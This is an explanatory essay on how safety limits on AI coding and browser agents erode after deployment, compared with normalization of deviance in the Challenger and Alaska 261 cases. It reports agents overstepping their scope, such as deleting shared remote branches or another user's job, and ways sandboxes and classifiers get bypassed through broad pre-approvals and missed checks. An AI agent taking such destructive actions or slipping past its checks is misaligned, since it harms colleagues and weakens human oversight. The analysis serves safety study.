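# How developer incentives erode safety constraints on AI agents after deployment

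## What limits does a deployed agent run under, and who can loosen them?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions itself, such as running commands, editing files, browsing or buying. A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's advice, but an agent acts on its own output, so it can mistakenly delete a file or send an email before anyone checks. Developers therefore release agents with safety constraints, or limits, on what they may do at all or without a person's consent. After release, companies and users often loosen these limits because an agent that stops less often finishes sooner and annoys people less. Whether the agent also does more damage depends on which limit was loosened and what, if anything, replaced it.

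### One task, step by step

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a case adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, which stores a project's files and their history. Some branches are on the programmer's own machine and others are on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the ones it would remove, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

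Agents work in a loop in which the model proposes an action, ordinary software around the model carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Limits can apply at several points in this loop. The model can decline the request at the outset, though a request to tidy branches would give it no reason to. Claude Code lists the branches without asking because listing them changes nothing. But reading can also be dangerous, because a file or web page may contain a prompt injection, which is hidden instructions meant to divert the agent from the user's task. Anthropic scans incoming text for these instructions and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

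Most of the limits apply to the next step, the deletion. A rule written in advance can forbid the command. If no rule does, the software can pause and ask the user, or pass the command to a second model to approve or reject. An approved command still fails if the agent has no network access to the server, or if the branch is one the server protects. If the deletion succeeds, a record of the agent's commands lets the team work out which branches it lost and restore them from a colleague's copy, if one exists.

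Booking a trip follows much the same course. Searching for flights needs little supervision; paying for one is where a limit earns its keep.

### The main kinds of limit

Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, had nearly all of these limits. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo it. A mistaken purchase is a nuisance, so Operator had to ask before completing one. It was not allowed to trade stocks at all.

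That second limit is the agent's refusal to do a task. OpenAI trained the model to refuse certain high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions, and the model refused them 94% of the time on a synthetic test set. OpenAI also blocked some websites outright, which does not rely on the model's judgement.

A confirmation, which coding tools call a permission prompt, is a pause in which the agent asks a person to approve an action. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 typical requests and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, reduced the risk by about 90%, and found that the finished model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. But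 a confirmation only gives users a chance to step in, and they can miss it because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that leads people to approve repeated requests without reading them.

Supervised mode demands more of the user. On email sites, Operator stopped working whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, with the network switched off. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, so the question of permission arose only for the other 720.

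Under automated review, a model or classifier allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Codex has Auto-review, and Claude Code has auto mode. In auto mode, file reads and ordinary edits inside the project skip the classifier, while most shell commands and web requests go through it. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that a plausible excuse cannot sway its decision. Of 52 real cases of overreach that Anthropic collected, the classifier let 17% through.

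Logging doesn't stop an action as it happens, but it lets people correct it later. OpenAI planned automated and human review of Operator's use after release. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit project files freely in auto mode, partly because version control records each change, so people can review the edits afterwards.

These limits differ in how firmly they hold. A sandbox with no network connection blocks every request it covers. A model trained to ask for permission usually does, and it usually follows written instructions too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) calls such instructions "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave", yet 14 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems it examined in April 2026 offered some form of written policy. Fifteen asked for approval during a task, and 16 let someone set the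 agent's scope, such as the folders or services it could use.

### Who controls what

The lab that trains a model decides how readily it refuses a task or asks the user to confirm it. When OpenAI switched Operator to a model based on o3, it trained the new model on data designed to teach it when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. Later training can move those boundaries again, and the user's settings won't show the change.

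The product team decides which modes exist, which one is the default, and what the fixed rules are. The team often works for the laboratory, but not always. IT Brief UK reported that outside developers who build on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 can set their own confirmation policies to suit their tolerance for risk.

The organisation that deploys the agent sets the next layer of limits. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, a guide for administrators, separates requirements, which employees cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. OpenAI applies such requirements to its own staff, for whom Codex must run in a sandbox and needs approval to access unfamiliar web domains. An organisation can also loosen limits. Administrators of Claude Code can list the repositories, storage and domains they trust, and Anthropic uses that list to define what counts as "external". The classifier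 then treats some transfers as internal that it would otherwise have treated as possible leaks.

Last, the user picks a mode, writes personal rules and answers permission prompts. Claude Code's modes range from Manual, which asks before most edits, commands and network requests, to a bypass mode that removes nearly every check. A user can also set a limit by typing "don't push", and the classifier will then block attempts to send code to the server. But Anthropic warns that this limit can be lost if the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message that contained it.

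### How one change cancels another limit

Because the levels overlap, a person can undo someone else's limit without changing it. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users in OpenAI's internal traffic had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". A Python script can do almost anything, so this one rule let Codex bypass the sandbox for almost any purpose. One settings file pre-approved a command that launches another Codex session with its protections off. Anthropic has seen the same habit among Claude Code users and suspends such broad rules while auto mode is on, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

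Product design can also override a user's choice. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When they set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the action as not requiring approval. They found no way to prevent this except by removing the tool. Under a permission policy, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely, so users who relied on chat mode's approvals did not have that protection in agent mode.

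Some limits lapse without anyone deciding to remove them. Codex fetches an organisation's cloud-managed requirements when an employee signs in. If the fetch fails and the machine holds no valid saved copy, OpenAI lets Codex run without them. This is a sensible way to keep people working during an outage, but it poorly enforces rules that users supposedly cannot override. Claude Code has a comparable gap. Its plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan, but not in a terminal session where bypass mode is available. The model is still instructed not to edit in such a session, but any edit it attempts will run.

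Other limits are harder to remove. Claude Code applies a rule that denies an action even in bypass mode. It also ignores a project's own settings file if that file would turn on auto or bypass mode, which keeps a downloaded repository from loosening the limits of whoever opens it.

### Ways to loosen a limit after release

Few companies announce that they are removing a safeguard. The change usually takes one of these forms:

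- The company changes the default. As Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans began to start in auto mode that August.
- The user presses an "always allow" button. By June 2026, Anthropic reports, 62% of Claude Code users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Wang and colleagues point out that such clicks only ever widen what an agent may do, with no principled way back.
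- Someone narrows the trigger, so that the confirmation survives but appears less often. Claude Code asks before certain deletions on external drives, for example, and one setting removes that question while leaving other deletion prompts in place.
- The list of exceptions grows. In its engineering article, Anthropic named pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the actions auto mode blocked. By November 2026 Anthropic listed it as allowed, subject to checks on the content. The list of blocked actions had grown as well, so a longer list of exceptions does not by itself prove that a product has become laxer overall.
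- The laboratory retrains the model to ask less. The confirmation feature stays, and the agent uses it less.
- The company replaces one check with another. Codex with Auto-review stops for a person roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode, because a separate agent now answers most of the requests.

### Erosion, relaxation and substitution

Suppose an agent used to ask before deleting branches on a shared server and no longer does. The user notices only that the question is gone, but the change could have happened in different ways. The product team may have grown tired of complaints and exempted deletions without anyone estimating how many wrong deletions the question had been preventing. That is erosion, a loosening of a limit that raises risk without anyone having weighed and accepted that risk. Or the team may have checked its records, found that the server keeps deleted branches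 for a month and that users almost never answered no, and accepted the small remaining risk. That is a deliberate relaxation backed by evidence. Or a classifier may now inspect every deletion in the user's place, which substitutes one safeguard for another. A substitution can still be erosion if the new check misses more than the old one and nobody compared them.

Four questions help tell these apart. What evidence preceded the change? What baseline did the company compare it with? Who bears the added risk? Can the change be reversed?

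Tests that a company runs after a change may justify keeping it, but they cannot show that anyone weighed the risk beforehand. Anthropic published its case for auto mode, including a study with 1,053 paid testers, on August 7, 2026, a week before the new default took effect. Readers can dispute what those tests prove, but the timing makes it harder to argue that nobody considered the risk.

Whether auto mode improves safety can depend on the baseline. Anthropic set out to test whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. In its engineering article, Anthropic called the same 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks and "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

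The user who chooses a looser setting gets an uninterrupted session, but colleagues may bear the risk because the branches on a shared server may belong to them. In a similar case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name on a computing cluster, which could have been someone else's. That person would not have seen a prompt or chosen a mode, so the user's consent to a looser setting does not cover everyone it affects.

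Reversing a change is sometimes easy. A Claude Code user who dislikes auto mode can return to Manual mode with a keystroke, and an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. But a user cannot restore an earlier model's tendency to ask. Even permissions that users granted themselves may be hard to withdraw. Michael and Roesner found that once Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, had permission to read or delete files in a folder, that session kept the permission for good. As far as they could determine, the only permanent remedies were the operating system's own controls, where available, or uninstalling the app.

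## How do organisations come to break their own safety rules without deciding to?

People who take a safety limit seriously can still loosen it a little at a time, through the proper procedures, without ever having to decide whether the total change is acceptable. Researchers who studied the loss of a space shuttle, a ferry, an airliner and two army helicopters agree on this pattern but disagree about its causes.

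### The Challenger launches

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, had known for years that the rings were being damaged. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent a decade studying why the two organisations kept flying the shuttle anyway. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book, describes a cycle that repeated from flight to flight.

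After a shuttle flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for. They studied the damage and judged it acceptable, partly because there was a second ring behind the first. After the next shuttle returned, they expected some erosion and compared new damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. When they found worse erosion, they repeated the process, starting from a higher level of accepted damage.

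By 1986, engineers had seen O-ring erosion on 14 of the 24 earlier shuttle missions, including nine of the last ten, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023). Engineers had also found erosion on the backup rings. NASA classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", meaning that a failure would probably destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. That rating constrained launches, but managers repeatedly waived the constraint because earlier flights had succeeded. One manager later explained that erosion was "no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight".

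On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol engineers argued for a delay. The forecast was about −1 °C, and they had too little data to show that the seals would work below 12 °C. Managers did not accept missing data as a reason to wait. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof. NASA had once required evidence that a flight was safe, but now the people urging caution had to prove that it was unsafe.

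The official inquiry pointed to production pressure, rule violations and a cover-up, which suggested that managers had knowingly gambled. Vaughan disputed both its facts and its interpretation, and concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct". Managers granted the waivers through NASA's own procedure, and Psych Safety, a guide to writing on safety at work, summarises her book as finding that nobody broke any rules. People inside NASA saw a documented risk that their colleagues had reviewed many times, though an outsider who compared the launch with the original design would see deviance. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable.

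Vaughan identified two conditions that kept the cycle going, production pressure and structural secrecy. The pressure came from a launch schedule that had already slipped several times, so everyone could see the consequences of another delay. Structural secrecy is her term for how an organisation's structure keeps information from the people who need it, even though nobody is hiding it. Specialists see only their own part of the work, and each level of management shortens what it passes upward, so a concern that starts as a page of measurements can reach the top as a one-line assurance that the risk is acceptable.

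The successful flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every launch had carried a one in 25 chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still have happened about 38% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, 24 successes cannot rule out a risk as high as 11% per flight.

NASA repeated the cycle with the shuttle Columbia. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem from an anomaly to an "action item" months before foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing in 2003. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that a woman at a NASA lunch after the second inquiry burst into tears and told Vaughan, "I can't believe we did this again." Sedlar and colleagues cite an analysis showing that reports of anomalies declined before both disasters. The decline could have meant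 that engineers were fixing problems, but the researchers who did the analysis thought it more likely that staff had stopped regarding familiar events as anomalies.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen focused more on the forces acting on people's work than on what they believed. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as moving around in a space with three boundaries. Work crosses the boundary of economic failure if it costs too much, and the boundary of unacceptable workload if it demands too much of staff. Beyond the third, the boundary of acceptable performance, an error may be irreversible and an accident can follow.

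Two pressures push work inside this space toward the safety boundary. Managers push for efficiency, which Rasmussen called the cost gradient, and workers look for easier ways to do the job, which he called the effort gradient. Staff feel high costs and heavy workloads every day, but they may get no signal that they are close to an accident.

The movement comes from small variations that people constantly try in how they work, because no procedure covers every situation. Rasmussen compared these variations to Brownian movement, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. They go in all directions, but people tend to keep the ones that save money or effort. Work therefore migrates systematically toward the boundary, even if nobody intends it to.

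Rasmussen did not regard every departure from procedure as a fault. He noted that people almost never follow rules exactly, which is why civil servants can stage a strike by doing so. An investigator who looks for a broken rule after an accident will nearly always find one, but it may explain very little about why the accident happened.

His argument about layered protection matters most for AI agents, because agent products use several layers of limits. When a system has several defences, breaching one has no immediate, visible effect because the others still hold. Nobody learns that the breach was dangerous, so the defences tend to weaken as long as the pressure to save money continues.

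Such a breach can easily go unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is dangerous, and that two independent checks each miss 10% of the dangerous ones. One action in a million then does damage. A team whose agent takes 5,000 actions a month would expect an accident about once in 17 years. If users stop reading the confirmations, and one check therefore catches nothing, the expected interval falls to 20 months. The risk has risen tenfold, but the team will probably get through the first year without an accident and may conclude that the confirmations were never needed.

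The danger of one person's shortcut also depends on what everyone else has done. Rasmussen traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium to decisions about equipment, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, made at different times and in different parts of the shipping business. Each decision-maker was trying to run one part of the operation efficiently and could not see the state of the other defences. By the time the ferry sailed, an ordinary variation in someone's work was enough to cause the accident.

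A new protection does not necessarily solve the problem. Rasmussen expected people to use up any added safety margin, and gave radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. Sedlar and colleagues found the same concern in later research: staff may treat a new safeguard as the solution to a problem and drop older precautions to save time. Developers could likewise remove a confirmation step because they have added a sandbox, which is sensible only if the sandbox covers the same dangers. Safety campaigns can counteract this tendency, but Rasmussen thought they worked only as long as someone kept them going. He put more hope in making the boundary of safe operation visible to the people who work near it.

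Morrison and Wears simulated Rasmussen's account on a computer in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* (2017). They used system dynamics, which represents an organisation as quantities that rise and fall and feed back on one another. In their model, pressure to improve performance shifts the boundary of what the organisation accepts, so the standard moves along with the work, much as in Vaughan's account. The simulated organisation drifted in a variety of scenarios and ended up "flirting with the margin", at very high risk of a catastrophic failure. Further runs suggested some ways to improve safety. The simulation shows that Rasmussen's assumptions are enough to produce drift, but it cannot show how many real organisations satisfy them.

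### Practical drift and drift into failure

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The same radar aircraft was controlling both flights. Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributed the accident to what he called practical drift, which the jacket of his book defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

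Snook adds that separate groups can drift independently. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* contrasts Rasmussen's cost and workload pressures with Snook's local units, which adapt central rules to their own conditions. These adaptations can work well for years while the units have little to do with each other, but they cause trouble when one unit relies on another to follow the written rule. The Codex users who pre-approved every Python command fit this pattern. The shortcut was practical for them, but the sandbox protects people only if exceptions stay narrow.

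Sidney Dekker, a researcher in aviation safety, showed how far an organisation can move through small steps that everyone has approved. In 2000 Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific after a screw mechanism in its tail failed. The mechanism needed regular grease. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, traced how the time between lubrications grew:

| Year | What changed | Flight hours between lubrications |
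|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | The manufacturer made its first recommendation | 300–350 |
| 1985 | The task fell at every second "B check", a routine inspection | 700 |
| 1987 | B checks became less frequent | 1,000 |
| 1991 | The task had moved to "A checks", which became less frequent | 1,200 |
| 1994 | A checks became less frequent again | 1,600 |
| 1996 | The task moved to a schedule of once every eight months | About 2,550 |

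After 1985 no single step lengthened the interval by more than about 60%, yet the final interval was more than seven times the original recommendation. Several steps were side effects of rescheduling whole inspections, so the people who took them may not have been thinking about the screw. Committees that included the regulator and the manufacturer worked on the maintenance standards. The interval between inspections that measured wear also lengthened, from 2,500 flight hours to about 9,550, although the manufacturer had recommended 3,600. Nobody required mechanics to record the wear they measured, so no one could track its growth.

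Dekker blames an imbalance in feedback. An airline can immediately measure the time and money it saves by servicing an aircraft less often. It cannot easily measure how much safety it has given up, and every safe landing seems to confirm that it has given up none. Dekker also explains why incident reports fail to catch drift. Before 1985, skipping a wear inspection at 2,500 hours might have counted as an incident. By 1996 the schedule no longer required that inspection, so there was nothing to report when it was skipped.

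The table simplifies the case. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had greased the recovered screw adequately even at the previous interval, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. That looks like an ordinary maintenance failure, but drift made it more dangerous. Under the 1985 schedule, one missed job would have left the screw without fresh grease for only 1,400 hours.

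### Can drift explain any outcome?

The main weakness of this research is that most of it starts with a disaster and works backward. Almost any organisation has a history of small departures from procedure, and an investigator who knows that an accident followed can present them as the steps that led to it. To learn whether drift causes accidents, researchers would also have to count the organisations that drifted and had no accident. Barkett and colleagues, who compare Challenger with the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, concede that they cannot tell from these cases how often such dynamics end in failure.

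The wider literature does not fill the gap. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 papers, including 13 conceptual articles and many case studies. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every industry it examined. But the reviewers searched for terms such as "normalization of deviance", so they mostly found papers whose authors already believed the idea applied.

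Some studies in the review documented the process before any accident. Naweed and colleagues observed train drivers at work, interviewed them and ran simulated scenarios. They found that drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals in order to keep trains moving, which made them more likely to pass a stop signal. Paletz and colleagues interviewed 28 people in aviation and found that experienced pilots grew used to flying in bad weather and took more risks than novices did. These studies make it hard to dismiss normalization as a product of hindsight, but they do not show how often it leads to an accident.

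Critics can also object that the theory fits any outcome. An accident can be taken as proof of drift, and a decade without one as a sign that an accident is coming. Barkett and colleagues come close to this reasoning when they write that the dynamic is invisible to the people going through it. Rasmussen's model does not help much either. Cook and Rasmussen call it descriptive in *Going Solid*, and a manager cannot use its three boundaries to work out in advance where the dangerous one lies.

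The theory becomes testable once someone specifies in advance the conditions and the direction of change. It predicts that managers who are under strong pressure, and who learn about costs quickly and dangers slowly, will loosen limits more often than they tighten them, often without new evidence about safety. If the limits in such an organisation stayed the same, or were both loosened and tightened as evidence came in, the theory would be wrong about that organisation. Outsiders can check this prediction, though it claims less than a forecast of disaster.

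Organisations that seem to resist drift pose a different challenge. Researchers have studied groups, such as aircraft carrier crews, that do dangerous work for long periods with few serious accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, draws on this work on "high-reliability organisations". According to the paper, these organisations can sometimes perform very safely with unreliable equipment if they manage its known weaknesses. They spread responsibility for safety widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision.

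Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe summarised the habits of these groups in five principles, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists. The groups are preoccupied with failure, so they look for trouble even when things are going well. They are reluctant to accept simple explanations. They stay sensitive to operations, meaning what is happening on the front line. They commit to resilience, so they can recover from errors they failed to prevent. They defer to expertise, so whoever knows most about a problem can overrule someone more senior.

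*The Six Sigma Agent* then matches these principles to parts of a software design. "Deference to expertise", for example, becomes a vote among several AI models. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns against this kind of move, because a safety culture is not a component that a company can install. The warning is persuasive, since a vote may catch some errors but gives a worried engineer no power to stop a release.

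Nearly all of the high-reliability research is compatible with drift theory. Rasmussen allowed for a counter-pressure, and these groups seem to supply one constantly. Their safety records should also be interpreted cautiously, since a long run without accidents misled NASA. But the research does rule out the strongest version of the theory, in which every organisation under pressure must drift. Pressure makes drift likely, but people can resist it through continual effort.

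### Does the theory apply to AI agents?

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes and recommends in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger points out that language models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when they encounter a prompt injection, yet companies build systems in which a model's output triggers consequential actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so vendors and their customers lower their guard or skip human oversight. He writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

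Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely on AI tools, had the same worry and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious, well-publicised economic harm. A month later Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. He included himself among the people giving agents almost unlimited access to their computers, and described thinking "oh, it's fine" each time nothing went wrong. He also admitted that he had predicted a headline-grabbing attack every six months and had been wrong every time. Those failed predictions are some evidence that the danger was smaller than he thought, or at least slower to arrive, and they do not support the case for drift.

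This version of the idea differs from Vaughan's. Willison describes deviance as "ignoring safety protocols", which is close to the explanation Vaughan rejected, that people knowingly break the rules. Part of Rehberger's complaint is about vendors that trust unreliable output from the first release. That is a questionable choice, but it isn't drift, because the vendor has not moved away from any standard. Barkett and colleagues point out that a new technology has no mature standard to depart from, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. Agent products do have starting points, though. OpenAI recorded which actions its browser agent Operator had to confirm at launch and how often it did so, and anyone can compare later products with that record.

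The comparison with older industries is strongest on feedback. A user notices every interruption but has no way to notice the mistake that an interruption would have prevented. Individual users can also go through Vaughan's cycle on a small scale. A user hesitates over an unfamiliar command but approves it, and nothing bad happens. After a few repetitions, the user clicks "don't ask again".

Rasmussen's account also applies to layered limits, because a team that relaxes a confirmation requirement may be relying on a sandbox that users have already loosened. Such a product can look healthy to outsiders. In *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, Allspaw (2026) applies an older pattern that David Woods and Dekker described, in which people invent workarounds to cope with a new technology, the workarounds hide its difficulties from everyone else, and observers blame human error after a failure.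 Allspaw constructed the software examples to see whether the pattern was plausible, so they illustrate it but do not test it.

The comparison is weaker on speed. Alaska's lubrication schedule took three decades to change, while a software company can change a default for all its users overnight and undo it just as quickly. One large jump can raise risk as much as years of drift, but Vaughan's cycle would not explain it, because there are no small steps for people to get used to. A bad estimate or a deliberate gamble might explain it instead.

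An organisation can reach an outcome nobody chose even when people explicitly decide on every step. Changing a software default takes explicit decisions, because someone has to write the new setting and someone has to release it. Alaska's maintenance schedule also changed through explicit decisions, and so did the software at the centre of the 737 MAX crashes, which could push the aircraft's nose down by itself. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing first meant that software for rare situations, then expanded its authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and assessed each change as acceptable. Explicit decisions leave a trail of dated changes, so drift in software should be easier to check than drift in aircraft maintenance.

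Software companies also have far more data than NASA did. If an agent completes 100,000 runs without an accident, its true accident rate is probably below about three in 100,000. A company can also test old and new settings on the same tasks, as Anthropic did before making auto mode the default in its coding agent. Such evidence can justify loosening a limit in a way that 24 shuttle flights could not, but only if someone notices the accidents that happen and future runs resemble past ones. Attackers undermine the second condition because they choose when to strike and have more to gain once many people run agents with loose limits.

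Finally, the hazard changes. The screw in the tail needed grease in 1996 just as it had in 1965, but the model inside an agent may change several times a year, and its replacement may make fewer mistakes or take on riskier work. A confirmation step that prevented damage in January could be useless by June. Anyone who counted only the limits would then see its removal as drift, even though the safety boundary had moved further away.

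### Signs of drift in a software product

How a company loosens its limits is therefore more informative than how many it loosens. Much of that process leaves traces in release notes, settings, test reports and internal records.

| What to look at | Counts for drift | Counts against drift |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the change | A rival's launch or complaints about interruptions, with no new safety evidence | New test results or a fix for the danger |
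| The baseline | The team compares each version only with the one before | The team also compares it with the limits at launch |
| The burden of proof | Staff must show harm to keep a limit | Staff must show acceptable risk to remove it |
| Exceptions | They accumulate and nobody reviews them | They expire, or someone regularly removes them |
| Near misses | The team relabels them as expected behaviour | The team investigates them and sometimes tightens a limit |
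| Incident reports | They decline although nobody has fixed anything | They decline after specific fixes |
| Direction | Nearly every change loosens something | Limits move both ways as evidence comes in |

The first row adapts a test that Barkett and colleagues propose for AI companies' safety policies, though they call it only partial. A company that is learning should revise its policies after new information about safety, while one that is normalizing deviance should revise them after competitive events. A company might finish a careful study and then release the resulting change in the week of a rival's launch, so an observer needs to know when the study began as well as when the change was released.

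Insiders may be poor judges of several of these signs. Dan Luu's *Normalization of deviance*, which applied Vaughan's idea to software companies about a decade before Rehberger did, opens with practices that everyone at a company considers normal but that horrify outsiders. At one otherwise pleasant workplace, for example, perhaps half of new employees left within a year. A recent hire who asks why an agent can delete shared data without a confirmation prompt may be raising a problem that the team no longer mentions in its own reports.

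Measurements can also mislead. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, explains that many useful signals in software are shares of a total, so one can fall because another has grown. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and asks for approval of 100. After an update, it also reads 1,000 more harmless files. The share of actions that a person approves drops from 10% to 5%, though no limit has changed. Software also changes so often that a fixed set of measurements goes out of date, possibly before a rare accident occurs. A steadier measure is to give each new version the same set of risky tasks and count how many dangerous actions get past all the limits combined. The team will need to add tasks as agents gain new abilities, but it should keep the old ones so that it can still compare new versions with the first.

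## Why do product teams gain from removing a confirmation?

Every confirmation makes the user stop and read it, and if the user is away, the agent waits. Some users abandon the task and others complain. A product team can count the abandoned tasks and complaints within days, but nobody can count the accidents that confirmations prevent.

When OpenAI released Operator, Futurism complained that having to approve important steps undercut the point of an agent that acts for you. It also quoted a subscriber who found Operator "simply too slow" but was annoyed that it failed to ask for help when it clearly needed some.

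Usage records can make a prompt look less useful than it is. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. But if only one prompt in 20,000 comes before a disaster, even a perfectly attentive user will approve nearly all of them. A team therefore cannot tell from a high approval rate whether a prompt is pointless or just rarely needed.

### What one prompt is worth

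A rough calculation shows how a confirmation prompt can be worth keeping for everyone except the company that decides whether to keep it. All the numbers are assumptions except the catch rate. Suppose a prompt takes five seconds of a user's time, at $100 an hour, so each prompt costs about 14 cents. Suppose also that one prompt in 20,000 comes just before an action that would cause a $50,000 loss, an average of $2.50 per prompt. If users catch 13.6% of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the average prompt prevents 34 cents of loss, more than twice its cost.

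Now suppose the vendor bears a tenth of any loss, through refunds, cancelled subscriptions and bad publicity. The prompt then saves the vendor only 3.4 cents. If customers leave slow products, the vendor also bears much of the 14-cent cost of the delay. In the extreme case where it bears all of that cost, removing the prompt gains it about 10 cents each time. It would then have to bear at least 41% of the losses to have a reason to keep the prompt.

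Over 20,000 prompts, removal saves users about $2,800 of time and exposes people to $6,800 of expected losses. Changing any one of the assumptions far enough reverses that result:

| Assumption | Value in the example | The prompt costs more than it saves if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Time per prompt | 5 seconds | Above about 12 seconds |
| Frequency of danger | One prompt in 20,000 | Rarer than about one in 49,000 |
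| Size of the loss | $50,000 | Below about $20,000 |
| Share of dangers that users catch | 13.6% | Below about 5.6% |

All of these values are plausible. A programmer who loses their train of thought is delayed by more than 12 seconds. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after seeing 50 or more prompts, so late in a session the prompt in the example would no longer be worth the delay. The prompt would also add less protection if a second safeguard already blocked most dangerous actions. A team can therefore have good reasons to remove a prompt, but a vendor that bears a tenth of the losses would want to remove it even without those reasons.

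A confirmation prompt costs much more when nobody is there to answer it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) ready in the morning. If it had stopped at 11 p.m. to ask a question, it would have lost six hours of work. In the example above, even a user who caught every danger would gain only $2.50 from the prompt, so a six-hour wait would not be worthwhile if an hour of the agent's work were worth more than about 42 cents.

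Some confirmations save time, though. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes in two ways. In one, participants checked the work only at the end. In the other, the software chose when to ask for checks along the way, based on how long people would take to check, find an error, correct it and redo the affected steps. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checks along the way, and tasks took 13.54% less time with them. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, so catching it soon leaves less to redo.

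The time that checks save depends on how often agents make errors. If an agent has a 2% chance of error at each step, a 30-step task will contain an error about 45% of the time. At 0.1% per step, that falls to 3%, and most checks interrupt work that was going well. Zhou and colleagues cited benchmarks on which agents often completed only 30% to 60% of tasks. Newer agents do better, so the same checks would probably save less time now.

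Users are also more likely to notice the value of these checks than that of safety prompts. A user who catches the wrong hotel dates halfway through a booking sees the benefit at once and may like the product more for it, which gives the product team a commercial reason to keep the check. A prompt that guards against a rare disaster earns no such goodwill, because almost every user experiences only the delay.

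### Why product experiments miss the harm

Software companies often test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with a group that keeps the old version. If the team measures how often something happens, the number of sessions it needs in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the rate with the old version and p₂ is the rate with the new one. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so a change with no effect would produce a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real effect of the assumed size 80% of the time.

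Suppose that removing a confirmation prompt raises the share of tasks users complete from 50% to 52%. The team needs about 9,800 sessions per group to detect the improvement. Suppose the removal also doubles serious harm, from one session in 100,000 to two. The team needs about 2.4 million sessions per group to detect that increase, or 240 times as many.
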